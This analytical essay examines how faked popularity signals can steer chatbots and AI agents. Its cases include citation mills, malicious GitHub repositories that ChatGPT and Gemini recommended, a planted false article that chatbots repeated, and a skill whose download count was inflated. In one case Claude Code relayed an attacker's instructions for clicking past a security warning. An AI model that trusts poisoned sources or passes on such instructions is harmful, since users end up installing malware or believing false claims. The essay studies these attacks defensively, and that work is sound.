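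Universities often treat a high citation count as evidence that other scholars respect a researcher, although people cite earlier work for many reasons. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim, Fengyuan Liu and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how easily they could fake a high count. They invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers for him, and posted them on sites that accept papers without peer review. Each paper cited the other 19, and Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, counted all 380 citations.

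The researchers, posing as their invented scientist, also bought 50 citations from a seller for $300. Each cost $6, hundreds of times the price of a Twitter follower, perhaps because the seller has to get them into articles that journals will publish. But one article can include many of them, and nobody is likely to delete an article over an irrelevant reference.

The researchers also surveyed academics at leading universities. Most considered citations when judging job candidates, and most of those took the numbers from Google Scholar. A hiring committee can read a candidate's papers and would soon notice that ChatGPT had written them. Citation counts matter more to outsiders, who can't judge the work, including anyone who uses the counts to decide which experts a machine should learn from.

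### What the law forbids and what removal achieves

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A business may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, or present a review site it controls as independent. The rule also bans buying and selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots or hijacked accounts. The FTC can ask a court for a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

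The ban on fake indicators applies only if the people involved knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and only if someone could use them to misrepresent his importance for a commercial purpose. A company that bought followers for its spokesman would break the rule, but a man who bought followers for the forum's star because he thinks people are too soft on beginners might not, since he has nothing to sell. His supplier could still be liable, because a business could use the same followers. The rule gives followers, likes and shares as examples of indicators but doesn't mention GitHub stars or academic citations.

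The FTC began by sending warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 about possible violations. Platforms do much more than the FTC to stop fakes. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. In July 2018, a few months after the investigation of Devumi, Twitter stopped counting accounts it had locked for suspicious behaviour as followers, and total followers on the site fell by about 6%. These figures show that the platforms are making an effort, but nobody knows how many fakes they missed.

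How quickly a platform removes fakes matters at least as much as how many it removes. A fake review that Amazon deletes after 100 days has already helped sell the product. If a developer collects training text while a bought vote is in place, removing the vote later doesn't remove the text from the collection. A single visit to a page may be enough to influence an AI agent that searches the web, so a platform that takes six weeks to respond leaves agents exposed for that whole time.

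### A repository that ChatGPT recommended

*Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a case involving both fake popularity and an AI recommendation. In October 2026, Island, which makes a secure web browser for businesses, reported on 88 GitHub repositories that gave attackers remote control of a victim's computer. The software worked as described, but the attackers had hidden malicious code in packages it relied on. They had also faked the repositories' histories and automated the copying of their code by other accounts, which GitHub displays as a sign of interest.

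One repository offered a tool for connecting other software to Shopify, a service for running online shops. Island's researchers opened ChatGPT without logging in, so that no earlier conversation could affect the answer, and asked for the best tools of this kind. The repository was among the top recommendations. It also appeared in Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results.

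According to Neely, Island can't say which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems at all. Neely goes further, writing that manufactured credibility "is exactly what AI-assisted discovery reads". That may be true, but the case doesn't establish it. ChatGPT might have recommended the repository because its description matched the question, it was easy to find through a search engine, or it really did connect to Shopify.

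An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could publish several harmless repositories with equivalent software and descriptions, give half of them fake stars and histories, and count how often a chatbot recommended each. They would need GitHub's permission and would have to make sure no stranger came to rely on the software.

### Recommendations for repositories with few stars

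Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026), an earlier investigation of a different campaign called FakeGit, suggests that a chatbot may need very little evidence of popularity. Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories from some 6,600 GitHub profiles. More than 800 posed as add-ons for AI agents, either skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular job, or MCP servers, which connect an agent to an outside service such as email.

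The researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini put one of the malicious repositories first, and ChatGPT listed three options and called the same repository the best place to start. Island's list of examples shows that repository with only five stars, so its popularity probably had little to do with the recommendations. Its name matched a very specific request, which may have been enough for the chatbots to recommend it.

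The researchers also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. In one run it recommended a safe repository, but it also offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's instructions, including how to click past a security warning. In other runs it examined the malicious repository, noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it. Island describes only a few conversations and gives no rates, so the results don't show how often these mistakes happen.

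Some FakeGit repositories did look more popular. One had 63 stars and 18 copies, and used the name of a well-known collection of skills with more than 67,000 stars. Island thinks this was enough to make it seem established at a glance, but doesn't say whether the attackers bought the stars. Another repository came from a profile whose name was one character different from an established developer's. This method exploits a real person's standing without fake admirers.

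The campaign's repositories also appeared more than 600 times in public directories of AI add-ons. Island couldn't tell whether the directories had found them automatically or the attackers had submitted them. Some directories copied the attacker's description, including its link to the malware. An agent that found the same add-on on GitHub and in two of these directories might treat the matching descriptions as agreement among three sources, even though one person had written them all, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

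By October, the count was much higher. *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that another security company, Apiiro, had identified at least 17,610 FakeGit repositories. In 34 hours at the start of that month, the attackers automatically changed nearly 14,000 of them, mostly to replace the download links, so any of these pages checked in September would have needed checking again.

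Apiiro also found signs that the attackers had taken over about 700 developers' accounts. It could confirm from earlier activity that 219 of these had belonged to established users. Such an account has a real history and may have real admirers, so a test for fake followers would not flag it. The attack is closer to misreporting what a respected person approves of, except that the endorsement comes from that person's own account.

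Repositories can also rank high in search results without fake esteem. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports on another campaign that Check Point tracked, in which repositories offered supposed desktop versions of popular AI models. Check Point found no sign of fake stars or copies, yet the repositories ranked among Google's top results. It thinks the attackers most likely chose titles, descriptions and web addresses that search engines favour. An agent that starts with a web search could pick up such a page. So when a chatbot recommends a repository that does have fake stars, the stars may not have influenced the recommendation.

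Island advises businesses to keep their own catalogue of reviewed add-ons and to give no weight to a listing in a public directory. Attackers would then try to deceive whoever reviews the catalogue, as they would the trusted accounts in a reputation system. Island also suggests trying each new add-on on an isolated computer first, which would expose malware but not an add-on that taught an agent bad norms.

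### An invented champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described a simpler test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when people asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as genuine. Some of the answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and the chatbots then seemed to treat it more seriously.

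The cause is clearer here than in Island's case. Germain had invented the championship, so the chatbots could only have learned of it from his article or from something based on it. But he had no fake followers, reviews or votes. He succeeded with a claim about himself on a subject nobody else had written about. One article probably would not have displaced a famous champion.

Google told him that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam, and that it was working to stop people from gaming them. OpenAI said that it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert attempts to influence its tools. Both companies said they tell users that their systems can make mistakes. Even if Google's figure is right, it is little reassurance to someone asking about an obscure subject, where a single false page may be most of what there is to find. An example would be a newcomer asking a chatbot which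 members of a small astronomy forum are worth learning from.

Germain's claim to distinction was a false fact, not a norm. But a chatbot that names the leading person in a field also suggests someone to emulate, and a person who wanted to be admired in a small community could use the same method with a more serious subject.

Companies have a commercial reason to try something similar. In June 2026, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that companies were seeding Reddit with material meant to influence chatbots. A company that sees its name in a chatbot's answer can't tell from that alone whether the chatbot found the material in a search or was trained on it.

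### An add-on with four thousand false downloads

The clearest case of faked popularity is a demonstration from January 2026, when the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill on ClawdHub, the public library of add-ons for the agent program now called OpenClaw. He used a flaw in the site's download counter to raise his skill's count above 4,000, which made it appear to be the most downloaded on the site. Developers in seven countries then installed and ran it. The skill only sent O'Reilly a signal that it had run, but he could have used the same access to steal their files.

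O'Reilly certainly caused the high count and the top position. He didn't publish an identical skill without the false downloads, so it is less certain how many of the developers installed it because it looked popular. The count misled human developers, who then installed the skill for their agents, so the demonstration isn't evidence that an AI agent would itself trust a download count.

O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do?", presented Elon Musk as an exemplar by offering to help an agent's owner think as Musk supposedly does. Musk's fame is real, but the download count was false and he had nothing to do with the skill. If the skill had contained principles under his name, it would have combined fake popularity with a false account of what an admired person approves of. O'Reilly only wanted to show that he could run code on other people's computers, so the case did not test whether agents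 would adopt a norm this way.

Skills are nevertheless a practical way to change how an agent behaves, because an agent follows an installed skill's instructions whenever they apply, without being retrained. Suppose someone published a skill called "How experienced astronomers answer beginners", filled it with advice to be curt, and gave it 4,000 fake downloads. Agents that installed it might be rude to beginners on many forums, and their owners might think astronomers just talk that way.

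In February 2026, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal. The scans look for malicious code, which doesn't include an instruction to be curt. The false comments in the gambling campaign used a separate VirusTotal feature and wouldn't necessarily affect a scan. OpenClaw also began requiring anyone who publishes a skill to have a GitHub account at least a week old, which delays an attacker by a week unless he buys an older account.

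Another of its measures automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. This lets users act quickly against malware, but four false accounts, which cost about a dollar to verify at the average American price, might be enough to hide an honest rival's skill.

These cases concerned software, products and an invented championship rather than norms, and most of the attackers wanted money. Such cases are also easier to find than attacks on norms would be. A scanner can match a malicious file's fingerprint, victims notice when their cryptocurrency disappears, and anyone can check whether South Dakota holds a hot-dog championship. If someone bought followers for a contemptuous forum member and chatbots began to recommend his manner to newcomers, there would be no malicious file to detect or theft to report.
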